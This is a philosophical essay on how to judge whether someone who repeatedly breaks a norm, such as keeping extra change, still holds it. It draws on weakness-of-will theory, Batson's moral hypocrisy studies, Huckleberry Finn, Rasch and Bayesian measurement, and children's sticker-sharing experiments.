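So if Anna mutters "I really ought to give this back" as she closes her purse, she isn't expressing knowledge that she is using. This comes close to saying that she doesn't believe it. How close depends on which of Aristotle's comparisons fits her. If she is like the drunk reciting verses he learned when sober, she holds the norm and has lost the use of it for a moment, since he will understand the verses again tomorrow. If she is like the beginner reciting the phrases of a science, she has learned the sentence without understanding it, because a science takes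 time to become part of a person. And if she is like the actor, she need not believe what she says at all.

Aristotle's other remarks mostly fit the comparison with the drunk. He says that the weak man recovers his knowledge as a drunk sobers up, and that he is likely to repent, unlike the self-indulgent man, who thinks he ought to pursue every pleasure. He compares the weak man to a city that has good laws but doesn't use them, and the wicked man to a city that uses its laws but has bad ones. To tell whether Anna is weak or wicked, we should look at whether she repents the next morning rather than at what she does at the till.

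Being drunk is a better comparison for rage or lust than for pocketing ten euros. *Weakness of Will* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) quotes J. L. Austin, who imagined taking two portions of an ice-cream dessert at a college dinner where there was one for each person. He gives in to temptation quite calmly, as Anna presumably does. Aristotle recognises people who deliberate and then don't stick to their conclusion, and he thinks worse of them than of people whom passion carries away before they can think, because it takes less to defeat them. But if someone can think the matter through, reach the right conclusion and calmly do the opposite, it is hard to see how she is like a drunk.

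### Davidson's account

The American philosopher Donald Davidson tried, in an essay of 1970, to describe such a person without denying that she makes the judgement. On his definition, Anna shows weakness of will in keeping the money if

1. she keeps it intentionally,
2. she believes that she could return it instead, and
3. she judges that, all things considered, it would be better to return it.

Davidson was certain that people do such things, but he accepted two principles that seem to make them impossible. The first is that if a person wants to do one thing more than another, and thinks she is free to do either, she will do the thing she wants more if she intentionally does either. The second, a mild form of internalism, is that if she judges one thing better than another, she wants to do it more. It follows that if Anna judges it better to return the money, she won't intentionally keep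 it.

Davidson's solution depends on the words "all things considered". Anna's reasoning might include these judgements:

- In light of the fact that the money isn't hers, it is better to return it.
- In light of the fact that she could use ten euros, it is better to keep it.
- In light of everything she considers relevant, it is better to return it.

All three are about what certain considerations favour. None of them is the flat judgement "it is better to return it", which is the kind that Davidson's two principles connect with action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares Anna to a detective who notices that all the evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard but hasn't yet concluded that he did it. Anna hasn't made the flat judgement, so she can keep the money without contradicting herself.

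Anna is still irrational, because a rational person does what she judges best in light of all the reasons she has. Davidson called this requirement the principle of continence. Anna has a reason to keep the money, since she would like ten euros, but she has no reason to act on it against her own judgment. So she can't make sense of what she did.

Many philosophers think someone who breaks their own norm can keep more of the judgement behind it than Davidson allows. Michael Bratman's character Sam is depressed and has drunk much of a bottle of wine, although he has to get up early with a clear head. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam replies that he thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway. Unlike the detective, he doesn't seem to be waiting for more evidence. If Sam is possible, as he certainly seems to be, people can act against a flat judgement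 too, and at least one of Davidson's principles is too strong. Alfred Mele suggests that this happens because a reward close at hand can move us more than we think it deserves. That fits Anna well, since she already has the coins in her hand.

On all these accounts, Anna can still hold the general norm while she breaks it. But breaking it need not be weak-willed. She might think that people ought to return money but that, with the rent due tomorrow, it is better on the whole to keep it this time. She might then feel sorry for the cashier, but she wouldn't accuse herself of having given in. A person can also be weak-willed in following a norm. Davidson imagined relaxing in bed, realising that he hadn't brushed his teeth, and judging that for once it would be better to stay where he was. He got up and brushed them anyway, because his feeling that he ought to was too strong.

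### Signs of weakness, and who else could show them

If Anna is weak-willed, we should expect her to regret keeping the money, make some effort not to keep it, take steps in advance to make keeping it harder, and accept blame. But she returns the money when someone is watching, so she may just want to look good, and someone with that motive can imitate some of these signs.

Accepting blame is the easiest sign to fake, because once a friend has caught her, a frank confession makes a better impression than an excuse. Confessing when nobody suspected her, or paying back what she had kept, would be stronger evidence that she holds the norm.

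Anna can also express regret easily, so private regret is better evidence. *The pertinence of incontinence*, which builds on Davidson, adds two more inner signs: surprise at one's own action and difficulty understanding oneself. Both seem right for a first lapse. By the tenth, Anna shouldn't be surprised, and if she still is, she may not have been paying much attention to her own behavior.

Effort affects how we judge people as well as what we believe about them. Aristotle says we readily pardon someone who resisted and lost, like people who try to hold in their laughter and then burst out. But we are surprised when someone gives way to a temptation that most people can resist. Ten euros is a modest temptation, so if Anna is weak in this respect, she is weaker than most. She can make a show of effort for an audience by hesitating visibly over her purse, but effort that nobody could see is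 harder to explain as a performance.

It is even better evidence if someone takes steps to prevent her own lapses. A weak person who has lapsed ten times knows roughly what will happen next time, and she can act before she has the money in her hand. Anna could start paying by card, so that there is no change to keep. If she wanted to look honest while keeping the money, she would have no reason to do this without telling anyone, since she would lose the chance to keep it. But we can't conclude much if she doesn't take such steps, because weakness can also lead people to put them off, as when Augustine, by his own account, prayed for chastity, but not yet.

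Whether someone has resolved to follow a norm is evidence of how hard they are trying to follow it. Richard Holton thinks that, in the central cases, weakness of will is a failure to act on one's intentions rather than on one's judgement. As *Weakness of will as intention-violation* (2007) explains, he counts giving up an intention as weakness only if the person shouldn't have given it up. *What in the world is weakness of will?* accepts that failing to act on an intention and failing to act on a judgement are different, though they usually go together, but says Holton was rash to claim that only the first matches the ordinary notion of weakness of will. Suppose that Anna resolves, on her way to the shop, to count her change and hand back any extra, and then drops the resolution at the till. She has been weak in both senses, and we know that she was trying to follow the norm. If she has never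 made such a resolution after ten lapses, she may agree with the norm, but she isn't trying very hard to live by it.

Someone could still do all this in private because she wants to look good in her own eyes. The social psychologist C. Daniel Batson ran a series of experiments on people who seem to want that.

### Batson's coin

Participants had to assign two tasks, one to themselves and one to another person. One task offered rewards and the other was dull. The participants believed nobody would know how they had decided.

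In the first study in *In a Very Different Voice* (Batson et al., 1997), the experimenters didn't mention morality. Of 20 participants, 16 gave themselves the better task, though only one said afterwards that this was moral. In the second study, the experimenters suggested flipping a coin. Ten of the 20 participants did so, and nine of those ten gave themselves the better task. With a fair coin and honest participants, a result at least that favourable to them would happen about 1% of the time. In the third study, participants could let the experimenter assign the tasks, and they were more likely to accept the assignment when it gave them the better one.

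We can't tell from the second study which of the nine people who flipped the coin and took the better task had cheated. About five of the ten who flipped should have won honestly, so perhaps four of the five losers ignored the result. People who flipped and took the better task rated what they had done as more moral, and this could be because some of them had won honestly and were justified in saying so. Batson tested this explanation in 2002 and found no support for it. He also found no support for the idea that participants cheated on the flip because they weren't thinking about social standards.

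Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999), in *Moral Hypocrisy*, considered two explanations for how the cheats could think well of themselves. They might misperceive what they did as moral, for instance by misremembering which side of the coin meant what, or they might avoid comparing what they did with their standards. The first two studies supported the second explanation. Participants also behaved more fairly in front of a mirror, which presumably made the comparison harder to avoid.

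Batson calls the motive behind this behavior "moral hypocrisy", which means wanting to appear moral while avoiding, if possible, the sacrifices of being moral. In *Why Don't Moral People Act Morally?*, he and Elizabeth Thompson contrast this with what they call "overpowered integrity", in which someone really wants to be fair but may give up this goal once she sees what she would lose. They report evidence of both.

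The two motives should lead to different choices if participants have to choose a procedure before they know how unpleasant the dull task is. Someone who sincerely intends to be fair has no objection to letting a stranger flip the coin, but a hypocrite would rather flip it herself in private. If we then make the task more unpleasant, people with integrity may openly abandon fairness, while hypocrites should prefer to keep flipping the coin and fudging the result. *Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?*, which reports three studies with 256 participants, found something close to the hypocrites' pattern. People were willing to let an apparently fair coin decide only if they could fudge the result, which suggests they fudged it knowingly.

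May (2017), in *Getting Less Cynical about Virtue*, draws a kinder conclusion from Batson's results. Participants who only wanted the better task could have taken it without flipping the coin, but they went to some trouble to make their choice look justifiable even when they thought nobody would find out. May argues that people rationalise like this only if they care about acting morally, and that otherwise they would have no reason to feel bad about unfairness. He also cites Dan Ariely's research on cheating, including a study in which people who could safely lie about how many of 20 problems they had solved claimed six on average, compared with four among people who couldn't. Most of the difference came from many people cheating a little, as though each cheated only as much as they could justify.

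May is right that the norm means something to these people. But someone who is satisfied by a fudged coin flip probably wants to think of herself as fair without caring much whether the other person gets the dull task. The experiments are mainly about motives, though, and a person can believe that she ought to be fair while having little desire to be. Most participants in the first study apparently didn't think that what they had done was moral. So if Anna turned out to be a hypocrite in Batson's sense, we could conclude that the norm won't make her return much money, but she might still hold it.

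### Huckleberry Finn

Unlike the weak person in these examples, who acts worse than she thinks she should, Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn acts better than he thinks he should. He is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck thinks he ought to turn Jim in, because Jim belongs to Miss Watson, who has never done Huck any harm. He sets off to do it, but when two men hunting for runaways ask who is on his raft, he lies to protect Jim.

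Jonathan Bennett made Huck a standard example in philosophy in 1974. On Bennett's reading, Huck sincerely holds a bad norm, but his sympathy for Jim overrides it. Huck can't think of any argument against turning Jim in, and he blames his failure to do so on his own weakness.

Nomy Arpaly thinks that this gives Huck too little credit. After weeks of talking with Jim, Huck has come to see him as a person like himself, which is a good reason not to betray him, even though Huck couldn't state it. Arpaly makes the same point with Emily, who has always thought it best to finish her doctorate in chemistry. But Emily feels restless and sad, has little talent for the subject, and is nothing like the people who thrive in the programme. If she quits on impulse, she goes against her judgement but does what most of her beliefs and desires support. In Arpaly's words, "an agent's best judgment is just another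 belief." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the traditional reply that someone who ignores her own conclusion has reasoned badly, however well things turn out.

Twain's novel partly supports both readings. Huck also tries to get help for a gang of murderers stranded on a wreck, and he pities two swindlers when a mob tars and feathers them. So, as Bennett would expect, his sympathy doesn't depend on whether someone deserves it. But after playing a cruel trick on Jim, he makes himself apologise. Pity alone doesn't explain the apology, because Huck could owe one only to someone with a claim to decent treatment.

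Bennett and Arpaly can agree that Huck believes he ought to turn Jim in. On a third reading, he doesn't believe even that, and only repeats what people say where he grew up. As with Anna and the stranger who pockets a banknote, we can look at what he thinks when someone else breaks the norm. Late in the book, Tom Sawyer, a respectable boy, offers to help free Jim. Huck wants the help, yet he is shocked, and he thinks less of Tom, which counts against this reading. Huck also blames himself on the river, far from anyone who might disapprove, and he expects to go to hell for helping Jim. (A fear of hell could be only a fear of punishment, so his opinion of Tom is the better evidence.)

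So Huck seems to hold the norm, at least in part. It is less clear that he is weak-willed by Davidson's definition, which requires acting against a judgement that takes everything into account. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Huck's judgement rests mainly on Miss Watson's property rights and leaves out his affection for Jim. He knows what he ought to do according to the only morality he has learned, but he may never have asked what would be best on the whole.

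### Depression, ignorance and forgetting

Some circumstances, called excusing conditions, explain why a person breaks a norm without counting against her holding it. They don't necessarily excuse her morally. Schwitzgebel notes that the skater who doesn't warn the others about the thin ice may simply enjoy watching them fall in. If so, his silence isn't evidence that he thinks the ice is safe, even though his motive doesn't justify it.

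Ignorance is the simplest excusing condition. If Anna didn't notice that the cashier had given her too much, she had no occasion to apply the norm. Forgetting is similar, except that she once knew. She may have noticed the extra ten euros, put them in her purse to return after a phone call, and then forgotten and walked out. In both cases, telling her the facts should be enough to make her go back. If she still keeps the money, we need another explanation.

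Depression is more difficult, because a depressed person may have all the facts and still not act. Bromwich describes a mother with postpartum depression who firmly believes it is wrong to neglect her baby but can't bring herself to feed the baby regularly. Such cases are a well-known objection to internalism, because the person's judgement seems sincere but doesn't seem to motivate them.

Internalists could reply that the depressed mother has some motivation to feed her baby but not enough to act on, since we can't infer from a missed feeding that she has none. Smith can appeal to his qualification that other things must be equal, because they aren't when she is depressed. Philosophers who think that moral beliefs can motivate by themselves have more trouble explaining her case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they trace a failure of motivation to a failure of cognition,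 but the mother seems to understand perfectly well what her baby needs.

Externalists object that Smith makes an exception for depression but not for the amoralist. But depression usually affects much more than moral motivation, whereas the amoralist lacks only moral motivation. The depressed mother may also stop washing, answering the phone, or cooking food she likes, and as she recovers, she should start feeding the baby regularly again without anyone having to persuade her that it matters. This difference is a good reason to treat depression as an excusing condition, but it doesn't help the stronger kind of internalism, which allows no exceptions.

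### When excuses run out

Schwitzgebel's rough rule is that we should reject an excuse if accepting it would make the generalisation about the person useless. He doesn't claim to have worked out the principles behind this rule, but it applies to people like Ben, who keeps driving towards a bridge that he has read is closed.

On the first morning, we can say that Ben believes the bridge is closed and forgot. If he does the same thing every morning for a month, that belief doesn't help us predict which way he will drive. It still helps us predict that he will slap his forehead when he sees the barrier, and perhaps that he will take the right turning if the car in front does. By then forgetting is a poor excuse for his driving, but it is still somewhat useful to say that he believes the bridge is closed.

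We might excuse Anna's ten lapses by saying that she dreads holding up a queue. We should then expect her to return the money when the shop is empty, and if she keeps it then too, the excuse fails. Or we might say that she was in a hurry on Monday, had a headache on Thursday, and was upset about her brother the week after. Each of these may be true, but we chose them after each lapse and could have found something similar whatever she did. If we accept them all, we can no longer use her norm to predict what she will do at the till.

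Weakness of will is in between. If we say that Anna is weak whenever she is alone with extra change, we can no longer predict that she will return it. But we can still predict that she will think less of a stranger who keeps a banknote, feel bad the next morning, and welcome a way to avoid the temptation, such as paying by card. So the rule lets us explain every one of her lapses by weakness, unless these other predictions also fail and we keep making excuses for them, saying that she hides her regret, doesn't notice what strangers do, and distrusts bank cards. Saying that she holds the norm would then let us predict only that she will keep stating it.

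People can reasonably disagree about exactly where that point is, because they need the prediction for different purposes. And if beliefs are stored representations, Anna could have one that doesn't help anyone predict what she does. We can't use the rule to show that she has no such belief, but we can use it to judge when we no longer have grounds for saying that she has one.

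## How much each kind of act should count as evidence

Anna could show that she holds the norm by saying that people should return extra change, by handing back a coin when the shop is empty, or by walking across town in the rain to return ten euros. She says it all the time, but as far as anyone knows she has never made the walk. Most people who hold the norm haven't either, so we need to know how much each of her failures should count before we add them up.

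### Easy acts and hard ones

In 1934 the sociologist Richard LaPiere reported that he had travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple, and that only one of about 250 hotels and restaurants had turned them away. When he later wrote to these places asking if they would accept Chinese guests, more than nine in ten of those that replied said no. Many psychologists took this as proof that people don't act on the attitudes they state.

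In 1963 the psychologist Donald Campbell offered a different explanation, that writing "no" on a questionnaire is much easier than saying it to a polite couple standing at the desk. An innkeeper with a moderate prejudice will refuse the couple on paper but not in person, and this is not inconsistent. An innkeeper who turned them away in person but welcomed them on paper would be inconsistent.

Stating a norm is usually easy and following it is harder, so someone who only states it may be moderately committed to it. A person would contradict herself if she walked across town to return ten euros and then denied that anyone ought to.

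Kaiser and Wilson (2019), in *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model*, describe how to turn this idea into a measurement. Someone who wants to protect the environment might say that climate change is caused by humans, recycle her cardboard, and give up meat. The stronger her attitude, the harder the acts she will perform, whether the difficulty lies in money, time, effort or other people's disapproval. Campbell favoured a strict version, in which anyone who performs one act also performs every easier one. Real people don't follow this order exactly, and a woman may give up her car for the sake of the climate and still throw a bottle in the wrong bin.

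Kaiser and his colleagues therefore use a model by the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, which gives only the probability that a person performs an act:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − δ)))

Here θ is the strength of Anna's attitude and δ is the difficulty of the act, in the same units. When the two are equal, she is as likely to perform the act as not. Suppose her attitude has a strength of 1, and the difficulty is −2 for stating the norm, 1 for handing back a coin in an empty shop, and 3 for returning ten euros with a queue behind her and no friend watching. She will state the norm 95% of the time, return the coin 50% of the time, and return the ten euros 12% of the time. If her visits are independent of each other, she has about a 28% chance of keeping the ten euros every time in ten unwatched visits. Her perfect record in company could also fit the model, because keeping the money in front of a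 friend would be embarrassing, which makes returning it easier.

On this model, there is no particular strength of commitment at which a person starts to hold a norm, so we can ask only how strongly she is committed to it. Researchers estimate the "cost" of an act from how few people perform it, so an act may count as costly just because it rarely occurs to anyone. Kaiser and Wilson therefore want researchers to predict which acts will be harder, and then check their predictions against the data.

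Campbell himself worried that the idea was circular. If we infer from Anna's lapses that her attitude is weak, we can't then use that weak attitude to explain the lapses. Kaiser and Wilson respond by measuring the attitude with one set of acts and using it to predict others. We could estimate Anna's commitment from what she does with lost wallets and borrowed books, then see how well that estimate predicts what she does at the till.

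### One scale or two

The Rasch model puts words and deeds on one scale. A person's θ determines how likely she is to state the norm and how likely she is to follow it when she is alone. Someone who says that Anna believes only that society requires people to return the money denies that the same θ determines both. On that reading, her neighbours' expectations explain her words and her behaviour in company, but not what she does when she is alone. If many people were like that, some of them would give speeches about honesty, which most people find hard, but fail to hand back a coin in private, which most people find easy. A single scale would fit this pattern badly, so poor fit would be evidence for that reading.

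Kaiser and Wilson tested the model on data from the 1984 US presidential election, in which Ronald Reagan defeated Walter Mondale. The 2,257 respondents answered 44 questions, 22 about each candidate, such as whether he set a good example or made them feel proud. A single scale running from pro-Mondale to pro-Reagan fitted the answers reasonably well. For each question, Kaiser and Wilson compared the variation in the answers to the variation the model predicted. All 44 ratios fell between 0.79 and 1.26, within the range researchers usually accept. Using the scale raised the probability of picking out a Reagan voter from 0.58 to 0.87.

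But two separate scales, one for each candidate, fitted significantly better. Some people voted for Reagan because they liked him, and others because they disliked Mondale. The second scale hardly improved the predictions, from 0.87 to 0.88. This should make us cautious about Anna, because a single scale can predict people's actions quite well without distinguishing between two states of mind.

The election is also a poor test of whether words and deeds that require a sacrifice belong on one scale. All 44 questions recorded only what people said, and the researchers relied on people's own reports of how they had voted. Kaiser and Wilson admit that the acts varied little in how much they demanded. Unlike Anna, who gives up ten euros, someone who prefers Reagan gives up nothing by voting for him in secret.

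An earlier study of environmental attitudes comes closer to her case. Kaiser, Merten and Wetzel, in *How do we know we are measuring environmental attitude?*, asked 787 people in eastern Germany 50 questions about what they did, such as whether they reused shopping bags, and 48 about their opinions of the same kinds of behaviour. All 98 items fitted one scale acceptably. The correlation between people's scores for deeds and for opinions was .65, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and it rose to .83 after correction for measurement error. That is high, although some people could still act differently from the opinions they state. The deeds were again self-reported, so someone who wanted to look green could do so in both sets of answers.

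Twelve of the opinions were about other people and began with phrases like "Most people who are important to me think I should". These items expressed beliefs about the norm, yet they fitted the same scale as the respondents' own views. Kaiser and colleagues conclude that all these items measure one attitude. More likely, the two kinds of belief usually go together because people tend to have friends who agree with them, and this kind of test is too coarse to separate them. If so, good fit is only weak evidence against the interpretation that Anna believes only that society requires it.

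Poor fit can also have several causes. *Attitudes and Defaults Save Lives and Protect the Environment Jointly and Compensatorily* explains that any systematic influence the model leaves out will make it fit worse, including a second attitude or a difficulty that affects some people more than others. For example, some people who keep extra change may just be unusually shy of cashiers. The misfit would support the society reading only if it lay mainly between what people say or do in front of others and what they do alone.

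### Putting numbers on Anna

We can use Bayes' rule to estimate how much each act should change our minds. We multiply our starting odds that Anna holds the norm by the probability of the evidence if she holds it, divided by its probability if she doesn't. Suppose the starting odds are 4 to 1 that she holds the norm, and the only alternative is that she merely believes society requires it. These odds and the percentages in the table are invented.

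| Act | Likelihood if she holds the norm | Likelihood if she believes only that society requires it | Doing it once multiplies the odds by | Failing to do it once divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handing back a coin, alone, in an empty shop | 80% | 30% | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Walking across town, unseen, to return ten euros | 15% | 5% | 3 | 1.12 |
| Saying that people ought to return money | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 2 |

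Each time Anna keeps the coin, the odds that she holds the norm are divided by 3.5, so if she keeps it five times they are divided by about 525. Our odds go from 4 to 1 that she holds the norm to about 131 to 1 that she doesn't. Even someone who started at 100 to 1 that she holds it would end at about 5 to 1 that she doesn't.

Now suppose that on five occasions Anna gets home, finds ten extra euros in her purse, and never makes the trip back. Those five failures divide the odds by only about 1.7, which leaves them at 2.3 to 1 in her favour. Hardly anyone would make the trip, whether or not they held the norm, so we learn little when Anna doesn't.

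When she says that people ought to return money, the odds that she holds the norm rise from 4 to 1 to about 4.2 to 1. If she says it every week, we can't keep multiplying by 1.06, because whatever made her say it the first time will probably make her say it again. If she refused to say it, that would be stronger evidence, since it would halve the odds. In general, we learn more when someone fails to do an easy thing or does a hard one. For example, the odds would triple if she once walked across town to return money and didn't intend anyone to know.

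(These figures couldn't come from a single Rasch scale. On such a scale, if we compared the same two people on every act, the odds that the more committed one performs it would always be higher by the same factor. In the table the factor is about 9 for the coin and about 2 for the statement. The society reading explains the difference, because someone who doesn't hold the norm still has a reason to state it.)

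Observers may already make some allowance for cost. Zhou and Albarracín (2026), in *Attitudinal and Behavioral Inference in Social Influence*, propose that people see a weaker link between a person's attitudes and behaviour when the behaviour is expensive or largely out of that person's control. If most people who like luxury cars can't afford one, we learn little about a man's taste in cars from his old hatchback. No experiment has yet tested their model.

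### How closely beliefs and behaviour go together

*Understanding Belief-Behavior Correspondence* (Granados Samayoa and Albarracín, 2025) gives a real example of an act that demands a lot of the person who does it. Many of the people who stormed the US Capitol on January 6 believed that a "deep state" had conspired against Donald Trump, but far more Americans with similar views did not take part. Staying home is therefore almost no evidence about whether someone believed in the conspiracy.

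Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa (2024) argue that the link between beliefs and behaviour is weak in general. In *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions*, they combined the results of many earlier meta-analyses and found that the average correlation between a belief and a behaviour was .11 for health, .07 for the environment, and .17 for all behaviours together.

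If half of the people in a town have some belief, half perform some act, and the correlation between the two is .17, then about 58% of the believers perform the act, compared with about 42% of everyone else. Learning that someone doesn't perform it divides the odds that she has the belief by about 1.4, so odds of 4 to 1 fall to a little under 3 to 1. If half of the people in Anna's town hold the norm, the invented figures for the walk across town also give a correlation of about .17. Those for the coin give about .50, so the coin is a much better test than the average act in this research.

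What Anna does at the till may be better evidence than the behaviour in these studies, because many of the beliefs studied are only loosely connected with the behaviour. For instance, the belief that condoms protect people from HIV correlates at only .10 with using them. Granados Samayoa and Albarracín suggest that a belief affects what people do only when they draw a practical conclusion from it, and that they are less likely to draw one when the reasoning has more steps. Getting from "people ought to return extra change" to "I ought to return this" takes one step, while getting from "this vaccine is safe" to "I will get vaccinated on Thursday" takes several.

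A norm is more like what psychologists call an attitude toward a behaviour, an evaluation of doing it as good or bad. These attitudes predict behaviour better. Albarracín and colleagues report correlations of .31 for protecting oneself from the sun, .41 for using a car and .44 for eating organic vegetables. The average for newly formed attitudes was .58, but they warn that the strongest results come from laboratory studies of choices people don't face outside the lab, such as voting on a fictitious policy. With a correlation of .4 in the same half-and-half town, one failure to follow the norm would divide the odds that someone holds it by about 2.3.

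Most of these correlations, though, are between what people *say* they believe and what they do, because researchers usually find out what people believe by asking them. If some respondents state norms that they don't hold, the correlation between holding a norm and following it may be higher. Glasman and Albarracín, in *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior*, found average correlations ranging from −.20 to .73 in earlier research. They expect attitudes to predict behaviour poorly when people state them in public and act in private, as Anna does. This is another reason to give her words little weight, but it doesn't tell us how much weight to give her lapses.

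Attitudes match behaviour more closely when researchers estimate them from many different acts. *Attitudes and Defaults Save Lives* cites pooled data from 3,338 people, in which environmental attitudes correlated at .54 with behaviour, however easy or hard the behaviour was, unless almost everyone or almost no one did it. This is another reason to consider more than what Anna does at the till.

### When five failures count as one

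When we divided the odds by 3.5 five times, we assumed that Anna's failures were independent. This means that once we know whether she holds the norm, knowing that she kept the coin last time doesn't help us predict what she will do next time. That is rarely true of people, because their lapses tend to have lasting causes.

Suppose one in five people who hold the norm never hand back a coin, because they dread talking to cashiers, and the rest always do. Suppose also that seven in ten of those who believe only that society requires it never hand one back, and the rest always do, out of habit. The percentages in the table are still correct. But once Anna has failed the first time, we know she will fail the other four times as well, so five failures are no stronger evidence than one. They divide the odds that she holds the norm by 3.5 rather than 525, and it is still slightly more likely than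 not that she holds it.

Five failures would even be slight evidence that Anna holds the norm if the people who hold it were the only ones with a lasting reason for failing. In that case, 20% of the holders would fail all five times, compared with about 17% of the others, who each have a 30% chance of handing back the coin on any given visit. So the same five failures could be nearly conclusive or hardly matter, depending on their cause. We can't learn the cause from more failures of the same kind. It would help to see what she does at a self-service till, where she could put the money in a tray without talking to anyone.

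The table assumes that people who hold the norm usually hand back the coin, but a weak-willed person may hold the norm and hand back the coin no more often than someone who doesn't hold it. Suppose we divide the 4 to 1 odds further, so that there are three chances in five that Anna holds the norm and hands back the coin 80% of the time, one chance in five that she holds it but is so weak-willed that she hands back the coin only 30% of the time, and one chance in five that she believes only that society requires it. After five independent failures, we can nearly rule out the first possibility. The failures were equally likely under the other two, so those two remain as likely as each other. The odds that she holds the norm are now about even, instead of 131 to 1 against, and further failures would leave them about even.

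We now need evidence that distinguishes the two remaining possibilities, such as private regret or what Anna thinks of a stranger who pockets a banknote. Suppose that 70% of weak-willed people who hold the norm would think worse of the stranger, but only 20% of people who merely believe society requires it would (these figures are also invented). Learning that Anna thinks worse of him would then multiply the odds that she holds the norm by 3.5.

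### Different minds behind the same conduct

This difficulty also arises outside cases of weakness of will. Conduct depends on what a person believes, what they desire, and how well they act on both. If we change our view of one of these, we can usually still explain the same conduct by changing our view of another.

Some economists avoid the problem by defining preferences in terms of choices. According to Paul Samuelson's theory of revealed preference, someone who chooses one thing when she could have had another shows that she prefers it. By this definition, Anna prefers to keep the money when she is alone and to return it when she isn't. But "prefers" in this sense covers everything that led to the choice, so we can't tell from her preference whether Anna thinks she did wrong.

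The economist Amartya Sen criticised this approach in *Rational Fools* (1977) with a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first boy complains that this is unfair. The second asks which apple he would have taken, and the first says the small one. The second replies that the first has nothing to complain about, since he got the apple he would have taken.

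The first boy would have taken the small apple out of politeness, although he wanted the large one. Sen calls this kind of motive "commitment". It can lead people to choose something they know is worse for them. If we saw only the boy's choice, we might conclude that he prefers small apples. We know he doesn't because he is indignant when the other boy doesn't follow the rule.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, state the general problem mathematically. They ask whether AI systems could learn what people want by watching what they do. They model a person as a reward function *R*, which represents what she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases and weaknesses. We observe only her policy π, which is what she does in each situation. Any pair that satisfies *p*(*R*)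 = π explains her conduct perfectly, and every *R* has at least one *p* that satisfies this equation.

At least three of these pairs are absurdly simple:

- Anna wants nothing, and her planner produces her actual behaviour whatever she wants.
- She is perfectly rational, and all she wants is to do exactly what she does.
- She is perfectly anti-rational. She wants the opposite of everything she does, and always picks the worst option by her own standards.

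Armstrong and Mindermann prove that these three explanations are among the simplest available, if we measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. (This length depends on the programming language, so they have to assume a reasonable one.) We therefore can't reject these explanations for being less simple than the one we find natural. They also argue, less formally, that any explanation we would find sensible is more complex, because it has to include a lot of detail about human biases. And for every sensible explanation, there is another of about the same complexity in which the person wants the opposite and her planner is reversed too.

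Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation wouldn't help. If we count speech as behaviour, that includes everything Anna would say about the stranger with the banknote. So we need assumptions about how people's minds work to interpret even the best evidence about her. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about what other people want and when other people are being irrational, and infer that we must share assumptions that we didn't get from observation alone.

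We have to assume that Anna doesn't systematically aim at the opposite of what she wants, and that people who regret something in private have usually fallen short of a standard they care about. These assumptions are fairly modest, since someone who doubted them would have trouble attributing beliefs to anybody. The kinds of mistakes we allow for also matter. Many computer models treat people's mistakes as random, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that such models go wrong when a person repeats the same mistake. With such a model, we would conclude from Anna's record that she doesn't care about returning the money. Other researchers have built models that estimate a person's preferences together with her biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards. These models would at least allow for the possibility that Anna cares about returning the money but is weak-willed.

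Observers can still disagree about how weak people generally are. Someone who thinks most people give in to temptation might estimate that people who hold the norm hand back the coin only 40% of the time, rather than 80%. Five independent failures would then divide the odds that Anna holds the norm by about 2.2 instead of 525, and he would still think she probably holds it. He and an observer who uses the original table would agree about what Anna did, so to find out whose estimate is more accurate, they would have to look at other people who show the private signs of holding the norm and count how often they hand back the coin.

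## Judging whether a child has taken on a norm

By three, most children will say that people should share equally, but many keep nearly everything when the stickers or sweets are their own. A parent who notices this may wonder whether the child has taken on the norm or only learned what adults like to hear. Psychologists can measure what a child says and what she does in the same units, which we couldn't do with Anna. They give the child some stickers, ask how many should go to somebody else, and count how many she gives.

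### Four stickers

Smith, Blake and Harris (2013), in *I Should but I Won’t*, tested 102 children aged three to eight at the Boston Museum of Science. Each child received four scratch-and-sniff stickers in a favourite colour. The experimenter told 58 of them that the stickers were theirs, and that they could keep them all or put any number in an envelope for a child who would visit later. These children then got an envelope supposedly from an earlier visitor and said how many stickers that visitor should have put in it. The other 44 children said how many stickers they themselves should share, and guessed how many an earlier visitor had left for them. In a second study, 59 new children predicted how many they would share if given the chance.

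The table gives the average answers. An equal split would be two stickers.

| Age | "I should share" | "I would share" | Actually shared | "Another child should share" | "Another child did share" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 1.76 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 2.40 | 2.82 |
| 5–6 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 1.15 | 2.35 | 2.20 |
| 7–8 | 2.00 | 2.09 | 1.71 | 1.90 | 2.25 |

The oldest children gave away close to the number of stickers they said one should. The youngest said they should give away nearly half of theirs but gave away an eighth.

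The children who shared had also said how much another child should share, so Smith and colleagues could compare the two amounts for each child. Among three- and four-year-olds, 70% gave less than they said the other child should give, compared with 58% of five- and six-year-olds and 24% of seven- and eight-year-olds. But the 70% is seven children out of ten, so the exact figure is not very reliable.

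Most of the other comparisons in the table are between different children, so we can't tell from the averages whether a particular four-year-old who said "two" would have given none. All the children were visitors to one museum, where most families who take part in research are white and the parents have degrees. The experimenter also watched the children choose. Children are usually more generous when watched, so the gap might be wider in private.

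### Why the youngest children keep them

The table shows that the youngest children thought they should share nearly two stickers themselves, which is evidence against the explanation that they apply the norm only to other people. They also guessed that the earlier visitor had left them almost three stickers out of four, which is evidence against the explanation that they expected other children to be stingy and saw no reason to do better. Smith and colleagues admit that this guess could be wishful thinking, because the children expected to receive whatever was in the envelope. Wishful thinking could also have affected their answers about how much the other child should share. When the youngest explained those answers, more than half of the reasons that the researchers could classify were about what somebody wanted, such as "I want to have stickers".

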